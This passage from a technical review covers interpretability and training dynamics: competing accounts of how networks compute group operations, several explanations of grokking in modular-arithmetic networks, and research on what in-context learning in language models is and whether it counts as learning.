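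In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed an algorithm that would work for any finite group. It relies on *representations*, which assign a matrix to each member of the group so that multiplying the matrices gives the same result as combining the members. The network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and then multiplies the product by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate c. The score for c is the trace of the final matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries). The trace is largest when the matrix is the identity, which happens when c is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the clock algorithm is a special case.

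Chughtai and colleagues found that the traces from two representations explained 85 per cent of the variance in the logits of a network with one hidden layer that had learned to combine permutations of five objects. They could also extract the predicted matrices from the hidden layer, and their ablations were consistent with the account. Networks with different seeds and architectures used different representations and learned them in different orders. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share a general family of circuits, but that studying one network does not reveal which of those circuits another will contain.

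Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. They found that almost every neuron received only a few distinct values from each input, and that these values sorted the permutations into *cosets*. In the simplest case, a coset is the set of all permutations that put a particular object in a particular position. One such neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from the first permutation and one of the same five values from the second. The two values cancel if and only if the combined permutation sends object 1 to position 5. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pairing of object and position, are enough to identify any permutation of five objects. Each neuron only needs to add two numbers and check whether the result is zero, without multiplying matrices.

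The mathematics explains how one kind of network could support both accounts. The answers to the twenty-five tests, written in a five-by-five grid with 1 for yes and 0 for no, form a matrix that represents the combined permutation. Researchers could therefore find the right matrices in the hidden layer even if the network had never multiplied any. The logits would look right too, because if each candidate scores a point for every position where it agrees with the grid, its total equals the trace of one of these matrices. Separating the two accounts requires looking at how individual neurons arrive at their values. Stander and colleagues did this and backed up their account with causal experiments, so theirs is the better-supported explanation of these networks. They say it took extensive effort to work out why the two papers diverged, and that being confident in an interpretation is very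 hard even in a setting this simple.

### Attempts to unify and revise the account

Exact cosets cannot explain addition modulo 113 or 59, because a group with a prime number of members has no smaller groups inside it to build them from. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks use approximate cosets instead. For example, some neurons in one of Zhong and colleagues' pizza networks have frequency 15. Since 59/15 is about 3.9, one of these neurons that responds strongly to a number also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below. It roughly indicates where the answer falls in a repeating cycle of about four numbers. Groups of neurons with other frequencies do the same for cycles of other lengths, and together they single out one answer.

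The paper compares this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which guarantees, for example, that a whole number from 0 to 14 is determined by its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. It finds the same approximate scheme in a clock network and a pizza network. This account usefully describes what the two have in common, and it fits the reason for using several frequencies. But it is more abstract, and the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured remain. Predicting which sums a damaged network would get wrong would still require knowing whether it was a clock or a pizza network.

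*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses how training produces these circuits in two-layer networks and finds that frequencies compete within each neuron. The winner depends on how strong each frequency is in the initial weights and how well its phases line up, which would explain why different seeds produce different key frequencies. The paper also divides grokking into three stages and describes how weight decay prunes the unneeded frequencies, turning a noisy version of the Fourier solution into a clean one. This agrees well with the cleanup phase that Nanda and colleagues described.

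*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that earlier theory tends to assume the Fourier description from the start. Sines and cosines can solve the task, but this does not show that training has to find them, so the paper tries to derive them from the statistics of the training data. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tests experimentally whether networks trained with different learning rules still use sines and cosines to compute modular addition. In its tests modulo 31, both networks it compares rely on a small set of frequencies.

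*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) defines a newer measure of progress, the *Fourier fraction*, which is the share of the variation in a network's hidden features that depends only on a + b. A feature that responded to each pair at random would score about 1/(p+1), or less than 1 per cent for p = 113, and one that depended only on the sum would score 1. Unlike restricted loss, the Fourier fraction can be computed without knowing which frequencies the finished network will use, but it does require knowing that the answer depends only on the sum. Nobody can write down an equivalent rule for most of what a language model learns.

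Nanda thinks people often overrate the result. He and Tom Lieberum first published the circuit in a blog post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), and he later added a review of the work beneath it. He is proud of it as proof that researchers can recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network, though he notes that they did not fully understand every detail of it. But he thinks the techniques are too specific to modular addition to be much use on real models, and that even a one-layer language model is far harder to interpret. He considers it potentially misleading to treat grokking as a key to how language models learn, because it appears only when the settings are just right and training repeats the same data many times. He thinks it hints that individual circuits may form in sudden transitions, but that this would need much more evidence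 from real models. He adds that something like "true reasoning" is plausibly a mix of many circuits with separate transitions, rather than something a model would suddenly grok.

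## Why generalisation comes after memorisation

The circuit for modular addition keeps growing for thousands of steps after the network gets every training example right. An explanation of grokking has to cover both why the network keeps moving towards the generalising solution and why it reaches the memorising one first. Most proposed explanations account for one of these better than the other.

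### Circuit efficiency

Perfect training accuracy does not bring the loss to zero. The loss on an example, −ln p, keeps falling as the logit of the right answer pulls further ahead of the others, so training keeps pushing for larger logits. Larger logits usually take larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, base their account on this conflict. They write the total loss as

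L_total = L + (α/2)‖θ‖²

where L is the average of −ln p, ‖θ‖ is the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) and α sets the strength of weight decay. A circuit is *efficient* if it produces large logits from a small norm. When two circuits both get the training examples right, the network can lower its total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other. It will therefore grok if it learns a memorising circuit quickly and a generalising circuit slowly, and the generalising circuit is the more efficient.

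Varma and colleagues first tested this explanation in a simulation with two lookup tables, one correct on all inputs and one correct only on the training examples. Training adjusted the strength of each table. The simulation produced a grokking curve when the generalising table was more efficient, meaning it needed a smaller parameter norm to produce the same logits, but slower to strengthen. When the generalising table was less efficient, held-out loss never fell, and when both tables strengthened at the same speed, held-out loss fell straight away. The simulation shows that these conditions are enough to produce grokking, but not that real networks meet them.

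Efficiency should also depend on the amount of data. A circuit that computes the rule already gets new training examples right, so it doesn't need a larger norm to fit them. A memorising circuit has to store almost every added example, which requires a larger norm to produce the same logits. With few examples, memorising should be more efficient. This implies a *critical dataset size* at which the two circuits are equally efficient, and grokking should occur only above it.

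The team tested this on one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 113. As the dataset grew, networks trained on random answers, which can only memorise, needed a larger norm to produce the same logits. In networks that relied almost entirely on the trigonometric circuit, the norm needed for a given logit did not depend on dataset size. Results varied a lot between seeds, though, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones.

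If this account is right, grokking should be reversible. The researchers trained networks on the whole addition table and then continued training on a subset of it. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the rest of the table fell from near-perfect to near zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100 per cent, an effect they call *ungrokking*. The researchers had only removed examples, whereas networks often lose old abilities when they train on new material. The collapse occurred at the same subset size regardless of the strength of weight decay. They had also predicted this, because a stronger penalty on weight norm does not change which circuit needs less of it. Ungrokking also occurred on other modular and permutation tasks, and on most of them weight decay again did not affect the threshold.

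Near the critical dataset size, neither circuit has much of an advantage. A network might then settle on a mixture of the two and improve late, but only to middling accuracy, which the team calls *semi-grokking*. They trained 200 networks, with ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least six ended in clear semi-grokking. Many others stayed near middling accuracy for millions of passes over the data before they generalised fully. Because so few networks clearly semi-grokked, and the theory allowed this result without requiring it, ungrokking is much stronger evidence for the theory.

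The critical size varies between networks. One semi-grokking network reached about 70 per cent accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, while ungrokking networks kept the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues accept that the concept is oversimplified, since the circuit a network ends up with depends on where its training began.

The account has two larger gaps. It assumes that the network learns the generalising circuit slowly, but Varma and colleagues leave open why it does. It also depends on weight decay, although Power and colleagues' million-step delay happened without any. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself may also favour efficient circuits, though more weakly, but they did not test this.

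### Weight norm and the length of the delay

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark attribute the delay to the size of the network's weights. A network with large initial weights can memorise quickly, but the solutions that generalise lie in a middle range of weight norms, the "Goldilocks zone". Weight decay takes a long time to shrink the weights into that range. This explanation fits their finding that changing the initial scale of the weights can induce or eliminate grokking.

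An earlier paper, *Towards Understanding Grokking* by Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), looks at representation learning instead. In its toy addition model, the embeddings have to form a regular structure while the layers that process them learn to fit the training answers. If those layers finish first, the network memorises before it generalises. In this model, the network generalises perfectly once it has enough data to determine the right structure. Varma and colleagues object that such a theory does not explain semi-grokking.

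Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, turn the weight-norm explanation into a formula for the delay:

T_grok − T_mem = Θ( (1/γ) · ln(‖θ_mem‖² / ‖θ_post‖²) )

T_mem is the step at which training accuracy passes 99 per cent, and T_grok is the step at which held-out accuracy does. The norms are the weight norms at memorisation and after grokking, and Θ means that the formula holds up to a constant factor. The rate γ is ηλ, the learning rate times the weight decay, for plain gradient descent, and at least ηλ for AdamW, the optimiser in most grokking experiments. Once the network fits its training data, the gradient of the loss nearly vanishes, so each update mostly multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ. The norm therefore shrinks exponentially, and the delay is the time it takes to fall from the norm of the memorising solution to that of the generalising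 one.

The proof assumes that the network memorises at a high norm before weight decay takes over, that the generalising solution has a smaller norm, and that the network responds almost linearly to small changes in its weights. The proof needs a width far above 2,000 to guarantee the third assumption, but the transformers tested in the paper had a width of 128. Truong and colleagues reply that the measured norms followed an exponential curve almost exactly.

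They report that all 40 runs with weight decay λ between 0.1 and 1 grokked. A linear fit in 1/λ explained 97 per cent of the variance in grokking time, and a linear fit in 1/η explained 92 per cent. Across seven moduli, the correlation between the measured and predicted delays was 0.91.

The formula fits the individual measurements less well. Cutting the weight decay to a tenth made grokking take only six times as long, while cutting the learning rate to a twentieth made it take about 120 times as long. At modulus 53, the squared norm fell from 5,366 to 188, a ratio whose logarithm is 3.35. The predicted delay was 1,679 steps, and the measured delay was 2,086. At modulus 127, the predicted delay was 1,004 steps, and the measured delay was 585. The formula ranks the moduli roughly correctly but understates how much they differ. The listed predictions correspond to a γ of 0.002, but the paper's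 fitted rate of about 0.00145 would make all of them 38 per cent longer. When the team used the formula to predict the delay from measurements made around the time of memorisation, the predictions for 60 seeds had an average error of 34.6 per cent, and 57 of them were too long.

The theory does better at predicting when grokking will fail. With weight decay of 0.01 or less, the norm fell little and no run grokked within 15,000 steps. With weight decay of 5, the networks never reached a high-norm memorising solution, and none grokked either. Other networks were trained to report whether three particular bits in a longer string contained an odd number of ones. Their norm rose after memorisation instead of falling, and none of the 15 runs had a delay between memorisation and generalisation.

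But shrinking all the weights by the same factor cannot make a network generalise. In a simple network without bias terms, it scales all the logits equally, so every answer stays the same. Another process must form the generalising circuit while the weights shrink. The formula is therefore best read as a rough estimate of how long weight decay takes to remove the memorising solution.

### From fixed to changing features

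Kumar and colleagues' account does not need weight decay. If the weights w stay close to their initial values w₀, the network's output is approximately

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀)

This is a linear model whose features, the components of ∇f(x; w₀), are fixed by the random initial weights. Training in this regime is called *lazy*. A lazy network can fit its training examples by combining these features, but if they suit the task badly, it will do poorly on new examples. With further training, the weights may move far enough for the approximation to break down. The features then start to change, and the network can learn ones that generalise. This is called the *rich* regime. On this view, the delay is the time the network spends fitting its data with poor features before it learns better ones.

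This explains why multiplying the network's output by a large constant lengthens the delay. With a larger multiplier, the network can fit the training data with smaller weight changes, so it stays in the lazy regime for longer. The account also predicts that a network whose initial features already suit the task will not grok.

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024) prove a related result in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*. For certain models with large initial weights and small weight decay, they show that training favours one kind of solution early and another later, and that the switch produces grokking.

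The best test of whether grokking needs weight decay is to remove it, and recent evidence suggests that at least some networks grok without it. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained a network with one hidden layer on addition modulo 97, using squared error instead of the usual loss. Without weight decay, it reached 95 per cent held-out accuracy after about 12,700 steps on average, and with weight decay of 0.1 it took about 13,400. A theory in which weight decay sets the pace cannot explain this result, because it predicts an enormous delay as weight decay approaches zero.

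Lazy training cannot explain every case of grokking, because linear regression can grok even though its features never change. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, also point out that most of the support for this explanation comes from shallow networks trained with squared error. They ask why deeper networks, and networks trained with the usual loss, so often need weight decay to leave the lazy regime, and attribute this partly to how computers round numbers.

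### Softmax collapse

The softmax adds up the exponentials of all the logits. Suppose there are three possible answers with logits 9, −9 and −9, and the first is right. If we divide every term by the largest, the sum is 1 + 2e⁻¹⁸, or about 1.00000003, which rounds to 1 in the 32-bit arithmetic common in training. The computed probability of the right answer is then exactly 1, and both the loss and the gradient on that answer's logit are exactly zero. Prieto and colleagues call this *softmax collapse*. In 32-bit arithmetic it happens once the right answer's logit exceeds the log of the other answers' summed exponentials by about 16.6.

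*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* examines softmax collapse, in which rounding errors remove the gradients for the right answers. The researchers trained networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay and recorded the share of training examples affected throughout training. Held-out accuracy stopped improving when the collapse set in, which happened later with 64-bit numbers and earlier with smaller training sets. With the smallest training sets, it happened before held-out accuracy had improved at all, so the networks looked like ones that never grok. To check that the missing gradients were responsible, the researchers set the gradients for the right answers to zero by hand, and generalisation stopped in much the same way.

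Their first remedy, StableMax, replaces the exponential with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 for x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) for x < 0

With this change, networks grokked without weight decay in settings where they had previously been stuck at chance. Their weight norms increased substantially in the process, which shows that grokking does not require a falling norm.

StableMax prevents the stall, but generalisation is still delayed. Prieto and colleagues attribute the delay to what they call *naïve loss minimisation*. Once a network gets every training example right, it can lower its loss by making all its logits larger, which changes none of its answers. They found that the gradient then points largely in this direction, usually towards scaling up the existing weights. Most of each step therefore just makes the network more confident, and without weight decay its logits grow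 until the softmax collapses. Their second remedy, an optimiser called ⊥Grad, keeps only the part of the gradient perpendicular to this direction. Networks trained with ⊥Grad generalised quickly, without the long period of overfitting.

The delay between memorisation and generalisation also depends on how the inputs are encoded. The standard set-up gives each number its own input unit, which makes individual pairs easy to memorise. When Prieto and colleagues gave each number a random string of 14 bits instead, training and held-out accuracy rose together.

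Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, trace the collapse to the order of operations in standard software. If m is the correct logit's lead, the software computes that logit's gradient as 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) − 1, which rounds to zero when m is large. The equivalent expression −e⁻ᵐ/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) stays accurate until m is about 88. They rewrote the loss to use this second form and trained networks on a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay. With the standard loss, held-out accuracy rose to 61 per cent, then fell to 23 per cent when the collapse began. With the corrected loss, it reached 85 per cent.

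This also weakens another explanation of grokking. In 2022, Thilak and colleagues noticed recurring spikes in the training loss, which they called slingshots, that coincided with jumps in held-out accuracy, and suggested that the spikes might cause grokking. Barron and colleagues show that the rounding error causes the spikes. When they corrected the error and used weight decay, the spikes disappeared, and networks learning addition modulo 31 grokked sooner on all five seeds. The spikes are not a general cause of grokking, but they may still have helped by accident in networks with a certain kind of normalisation and no weight decay, because they make the weights larger and so reduce the effective learning rate.

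### Competing timescales

Song and Ye measured how slow generalising is, without addressing why. For each model size, they recorded how many passes over the data a transformer needed to generalise on modular division, and how many an identical transformer needed to memorise the same number of random answers. They hypothesised that a network memorises first only if memorising is faster, so grokking should begin at the model size where the two times are equal.

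A network's capacity to memorise its training set does not by itself determine whether grokking occurs, since networks with enough capacity can still generalise without a delay. The size required can be estimated from a measured transformer capacity of about 0.785 bits per parameter. Half of the division table modulo 97 contains 4,656 answers at about 6.6 bits each, or roughly 31,000 bits in total, so a transformer would need about 39,000 parameters to memorise them.

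Larger networks did both faster, but memorising sped up more steeply. The times approximately followed

T_gen = A · pᵃ · P⁻ᵇ and T_mem = B · exp(γf)

where P is the number of parameters, p is the modulus and f is the share of the network's capacity that the training set would fill. (The γ here is a fitted constant, unrelated to the rate in the norm formula.) Making a network larger reduces f, so T_mem drops rapidly at first, and at some size it falls below T_gen.

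Across ten primes between 97 and 139, the network size at which the two times crossed had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which grokking was observed to begin. However, grokking typically began at a size about 32 per cent below the predicted one. When Song and Ye extended the fitted curves to larger primes, the curves stopped crossing at about p = 168, above which no network of any size should grok consistently. This roughly matches the narrowing they observed, although they still found cases of grokking at 173, 181 and 191.

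Ten primes is a small sample, and the offset changes with the training settings, so it would need to be recalibrated for each new set-up. T_gen is also hard to measure cleanly, because a network may be memorising while it learns to generalise. But the speed of memorising is measured on random data, which has no rule to learn, so the agreement is hard to dismiss as a restatement of the grokking curve.

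### Low rank: cause or symptom

A grokked network is simpler inside than one that has only memorised, and some researchers have proposed that pressure towards simplicity causes grokking. One measure of simplicity is the *effective rank* of a weight matrix, which is roughly the number of independent directions that the matrix makes substantial use of. Mehendale and Chopra calculate it from the matrix's singular values σ, which give its strength in each direction:

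effective rank = exp(−Σ s_i ln s_i), with s_i = σ_i / Σ σ_j

A matrix with k equally strong directions and no others has an effective rank of k.

In one study of 29 transformers that grokked addition modulo 97, all memorised the training data within 250 steps but took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95 per cent held-out accuracy. The effective rank of the first MLP matrix fell fastest about 900 steps after a network reached that accuracy, however late it did so. Networks that memorised without grokking lost 15 to 23 per cent of their effective rank, against about 60 per cent in those that grokked. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) likewise finds that the effective rank of the embedding reaches its lowest level well after grokking begins.

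Effective rank began to fall before its steepest drop, about 1,900 steps before held-out accuracy reached 95 per cent, when that accuracy averaged 34 per cent. The number of directions needed to keep the network's outputs nearly unchanged also shrank while accuracy was rising, during the cleanup phase. Compression is therefore better described as part of the transition than as something that follows it. Even if compression had come first, that would not have shown that it caused the transition. Mehendale and Chopra also found that the embeddings became more periodic before grokking in nearly every transformer that grokked, but the same happened in all seven that never did.

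Their intervention is more informative than the timing. If low rank causes grokking, imposing it from the start should make grokking come sooner. They limited a matrix W to rank r by writing it as a product AB with r as the inner dimension. Because this changes how training proceeds even when r is too large to limit anything, they compared the capped networks with a control that had the product form and no effective cap. The table shows how many of five seeds grokked:

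| Rank limit | First MLP matrix | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 128 (control) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Capping the embedding stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking, even though a finished network needs only about eight directions in it. Capping the MLP matrix never lowered the average time to grok, apart from a single run at rank 8, which is below the 13 directions the solution needs. In the simpler network with one hidden layer, the control, which used the product form without a cap, cut the time to grok from about 12,500 steps to 1,700. Adding a cap of 32 raised it to 4,100, so the cap slowed grokking but would have appeared to speed it up if compared only with the original network.

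The results for the embedding are noisy, as the difference between ranks 24 and 32 shows. The control took about 18,000 steps to grok on average, and the main transformer runs lasted only 25,000, so some of the runs that failed to grok may have ended too early. Still, the results don't suggest that low rank makes grokking happen earlier. A network may need spare directions while it searches for the right ones, even if it later discards the spares. The results are evidence against low rank as a cause of grokking, but they have little bearing on circuit efficiency, which concerns the size of the weights, because the experiment did not restrict that size.

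### Which accounts fit together

Circuit efficiency and competing timescales complement each other. Efficiency explains why the generalising solution eventually replaces the memorising one under weight decay, and the speeds at which the two circuits grow determine whether the network memorises first. In Varma and colleagues' simulation, the delay disappeared when both circuits grew equally fast, and Song and Ye found the same in small transformers. The norm formula is consistent with both explanations and estimates how long the replacement takes.

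Softmax collapse is compatible with all of these explanations. It explains why networks without weight decay often get stuck, and it suggests that weight decay also helps by keeping the logits from growing without limit. It does not explain the delay, since networks still grok late after the rounding error is gone.

A falling norm is one of several routes to generalisation, so accounts that require it cannot explain all grokking. Truong and colleagues prove that the norm must fall, but only for training with weight decay and under their other assumptions. The StableMax networks grokked while their norms rose, and Kumar and colleagues had already seen the same in a small network.

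The main disagreement is about why generalisation is slow. Kumar and colleagues attribute it to the features the network starts with, and Prieto and colleagues to a gradient that mostly makes the logits larger. Both could be true of the same network, since a network that is scaling up its existing weights is not learning new features. But ⊥Grad leaves the initial features unchanged and still removes the delay on Prieto and colleagues' tasks, which suggests that poor initial features alone do not explain the delay there. Running ⊥Grad on networks whose outputs had been multiplied by a large constant would be a more direct test. If the delay remained, the lazy start would have to be part of the cause.

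## What in-context learning is

Unlike grokking, in-context learning happens with the weights fixed. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and set it tasks purely through the text of the prompt. The prompt could contain an instruction, some worked examples, or both, and the model only had to predict what came next. For instance:

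Peru → Lima, Kenya → Nairobi, Norway → Oslo, Japan →

A model that has picked up the task continues with "Tokyo". In symbols, it predicts the answer y to a query x from

P(y | x₁, y₁, …, x_K, y_K, x)

where the pairs from (x₁, y₁) to (x_K, y_K) are the K worked examples. If the next prompt pairs countries with their currencies, the same model with the same weights should answer "yen". Nothing carries over from one prompt to the next.

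Zero-shot prompts contain only an instruction, and one-shot prompts add one example. Few-shot prompts for GPT-3 typically had 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit in its 2,048-token context window. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3 per cent correctly with no examples, 68.0 per cent with one and 71.2 per cent with a few-shot prompt. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller models, which often gained less from the examples.

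### The same fact in the prompt and in the weights

In-weights learning stores what a task needs in the weights during training. The capitals prompt depends on this too, because "Tokyo" appears nowhere in it. The model learned the capital of Japan in pretraining, and the examples only indicate which fact about Japan to give.

A model can learn a single fact from its prompt or from training. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) includes the invented sentence "Cxx1h lives in Kjheergg". If that sentence is in the prompt, the model can say where Cxx1h lives, but only while the sentence is there. If engineers train the model on the sentence until it has stored the fact, it can answer later prompts that don't include the sentence.

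The two sources can conflict. With the sentence in the prompt, the original model in that study named Kjheergg with near certainty. A copy that was fine-tuned, or trained further, on a narrower dataset gave Kjheergg a probability of about 16 per cent and another city, Kxxh, about 64 per cent, presumably because it had stored Kxxh during fine-tuning. With some other names, the copy still followed the prompt. A correct answer about a real fact therefore doesn't show which source the model used, so many experiments use invented material.

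### Few-shot accuracy and token-loss difference

Researchers have used "in-context learning" for two different measurements, which Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compare in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* One is *few-shot accuracy*, the share of new queries that a model answers correctly after a handful of worked examples. Each of their prompts had ten examples and did not contain the answer to the query.

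The *token-loss difference* measures how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones:

token-loss difference = L₅₀ − L₅₀₀

Here L₅₀ is the average loss on the 50th token of a text, and L₅₀₀ is the average loss on the 500th. Yin and Steinhardt averaged over 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large public corpus. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues used the same quantity with the opposite sign, and researchers came to call it the "ICL score". Yin and Steinhardt recommend the separate name to avoid confusion.

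A model can improve on either measure without improving on the other. These invented figures show how:

| Model | L₅₀ | L₅₀₀ | Token-loss difference | Few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3.4 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 40% |
| Better at copying names | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 40% |
| Better at worked examples | 3.4 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 70% |
| Better at early tokens | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 40% |

A model that gets better at copying names from earlier in a text will improve more at token 500 of a long story about Tess Orlo than at token 50, because more names have come up by then. This does not help with the capitals prompt, which contains no "Tokyo" to copy. A model that gets better at using worked examples will name more capitals correctly, but its average losses hardly change because ordinary text contains few such lists. The last row shows another problem with the token-loss difference, which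 can fall even though the model has become better at predicting both tokens.

Yin and Steinhardt found this separation in real models. They disabled attention heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In models above 345 million parameters, different heads mattered most for few-shot accuracy and for the token-loss difference, though the two groups' effects on the token-loss difference became more similar as models grew. Anyone who claims that a component "drives in-context learning" therefore needs to specify the measure.

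Few-shot performance also depends on which examples the prompt contains. According to *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning* (2023), it can range from nearly random to comparable with the best systems.

### Recognising a task and learning one

The capitals prompt is ambiguous because Lima, Nairobi and Oslo are also the largest cities in their countries. If the query were Turkey, the answer could be Ankara or Istanbul. Adding "Australia → Canberra" shows that the task is to name capitals, since Sydney is larger. The model already has both mappings and only has to identify which one fits the examples, which is called *task recognition*. In *task learning*, the model has to work out a new mapping from the examples.

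Pan and colleagues drew this distinction in 2023. Brown and colleagues had deliberately left the question open and used "in-context learning" to cover both possibilities.

Theoretical work gives reason to expect that much of in-context learning is task recognition. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) analyses a model whose pretraining text is a mixture of hidden tasks, and proves under mild assumptions that the model can pick up any of these tasks efficiently from examples in the prompt. The paper concludes that in-context learning in this setting is more about identifying a task than learning it. This conclusion partly reflects the set-up, since every task in the proof is already in the pretraining mixture.

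A model may not rely on recognition at every stage of training, even when recognition is the best strategy for the training objective. In a toy problem from *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026), models train on prompts from a fixed set of regression tasks and then face a new one. A model would minimise training error by treating every prompt as one of the training tasks, but it would then fail on any other task. Partway through training, the models approximated a solution that also works on new tasks, and they memorised the training set only later.

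### Random, flipped and invented mappings

Researchers can test for recognition by labelling the examples in a prompt at random, such as by marking film reviews "positive" or "negative" regardless of what they say. A model that had to learn the mapping from these examples could only guess. In 2022, Min and colleagues reported that models often still classified new items correctly, as Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) recount in *Illusion or Algorithm?* This is good evidence that examples can help on familiar tasks by indicating what the task is. It doesn't show that models can't learn from labels, because these models didn't need to.

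Flipping the labels in a prompt tests whether a model is recognising a familiar task or learning the mapping it is shown. If every good review in the prompt is labelled "negative" and every bad one "positive", a model that has merely recognised sentiment classification will give the usual labels, while one that has learned the mapping will reverse them. Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that smaller models relied heavily on what the labels normally mean, while large models could learn from labels unrelated in meaning to the task. This learning is limited, since a model that learns to call good reviews "foo" may already know how to tell good reviews from bad ones.

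Those results come from models that are now several generations old. In a newer study, Niu and colleagues invented the whole task, though they too used an older series of models, Pythia. In one test, the prompt contains examples such as "40 ids node → ids" and "Tim crane yes → crane", and the model must complete "total mark Yolk →" with "mark", the word in the middle. In another, the right label depends on whether a particular token occurs in a random sequence. The training text is very unlikely to contain these sequences, so a model cannot succeed by recalling them.

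The Pythia models could detect and follow patterns of this kind, but did worse when the patterns used rare tokens. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is more than memorisation but is not a symbolic algorithm, which would treat all tokens alike. Their case against memorisation is stronger than their case against a symbolic algorithm, because a model may have poor embeddings for tokens it has seldom seen, and this could lower its accuracy even if the steps that followed were symbolic.

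### Whether it is learning at all

De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, starts from a definition used in computational learning theory. A learner sees examples drawn from a distribution P. It has learned the task if, for any distribution Q over the same inputs,

Pr[error on data from Q ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

where ε and δ are both below one half. The definition doesn't require the learner to store anything in its weights, so a frozen model with a prompt can qualify. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning. However, this only establishes that the definition can apply. Whether a given model satisfies it on a given task is an empirical question.

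De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine artificial tasks, with up to 100 examples in the prompt. For five of the tasks, the table compares the models with the best of three conventional methods (a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a small neural network). The language-model figures are averages across models for the best type of prompt.

| Task | Language models | Conventional method |
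|---|---|---|
| Find a fixed pattern in a string | 94% | 87% |
| Decide whether a string has an even number of zeros | 80% | 95% |
| Check whether one string reverses another | 61% | 72% |
| Check the result of operations on a stack | 73% | 72% |
| Check a vending machine's final balance | 81% | 84% |

De Wynter deliberately mislabelled about 5 per cent of the data, so a method that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 95 per cent. The conventional methods had an advantage in the comparison because they had 2,000 training examples.

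Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples, so a ten-example test may understate what a model can do with an unfamiliar task. De Wynter also replaced the instructions with random words. Accuracy started low, but with enough examples it came close to the results with real instructions, so the models must have been getting much of what they needed from the examples. The order of the examples had little effect, although earlier studies had found models sensitive to it. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that experiments on in-context learning often contradict one another because the results are sensitive to the settings.

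Accuracy fell when the test inputs came from a different distribution. The decline was steepest with chain-of-thought prompts, which lay out intermediate steps. It was more than three times as steep with these prompts as with examples alone. De Wynter takes this as evidence that the models pick up statistical regularities in the prompt instead of the underlying rule, and concludes that in-context learning is a weak form of learning.

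"Weak" seems fair, but these results don't show that the models failed to learn. In the usual version of the definition, the examples and the test come from the same distribution, and de Wynter's version is stricter. Conventional methods such as decision trees, which do learn, also got worse under the shift on every task where de Wynter tried them, except the one about even zeros. The study left out reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. De Wynter expects them to do better but to remain brittle, and the scores of these four older models are a poor guide to current systems.

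Part of the dispute is about the word "learning", and people can agree on everything a model does while disagreeing about whether to call it that. Some psychological theories require a learner to retain what it has learned. In-context learning does not meet this requirement because the model retains nothing from the prompt afterward.

How far recognition can reach is a more substantive question. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, consider instructions that pretraining never paired with the intended task. Their example is a speaker of Indian English who writes "revert" to mean "reply" to a model that associates the word with undoing changes. If the model knows the task and the examples distinguish it from the alternatives, the error after N examples is at most

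βe^(−αN) + ε

for large enough N. Here α depends on how easily the examples separate the right task from its closest rival, β collects effects that do not grow with N, and ε is the gap between the actual model and an idealised predictor. One odd instruction, even if the prompt repeats it throughout, misleads by a fixed amount, while each new example adds evidence for the right task. If every example has a different odd instruction, the misleading effect can grow as well, and more examples may not help. The result is conditional, because pretraining data do not determine how a model treats an instruction it never saw with the task. Tong and colleagues have to assume that its behaviour extends smoothly from familiar instructions, and ε must stay small for the actual model to benefit.

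In this theory, a model cannot select a task that had zero probability in pretraining, no matter how many examples it sees. It can still carry out such a task if given a plan that breaks it into familiar steps, such as extracting a field from a record and then converting it. Errors accumulate across steps, so a single unreliable step can spoil the result. Tong and colleagues assume the plan is provided and do not address how a model would find one.

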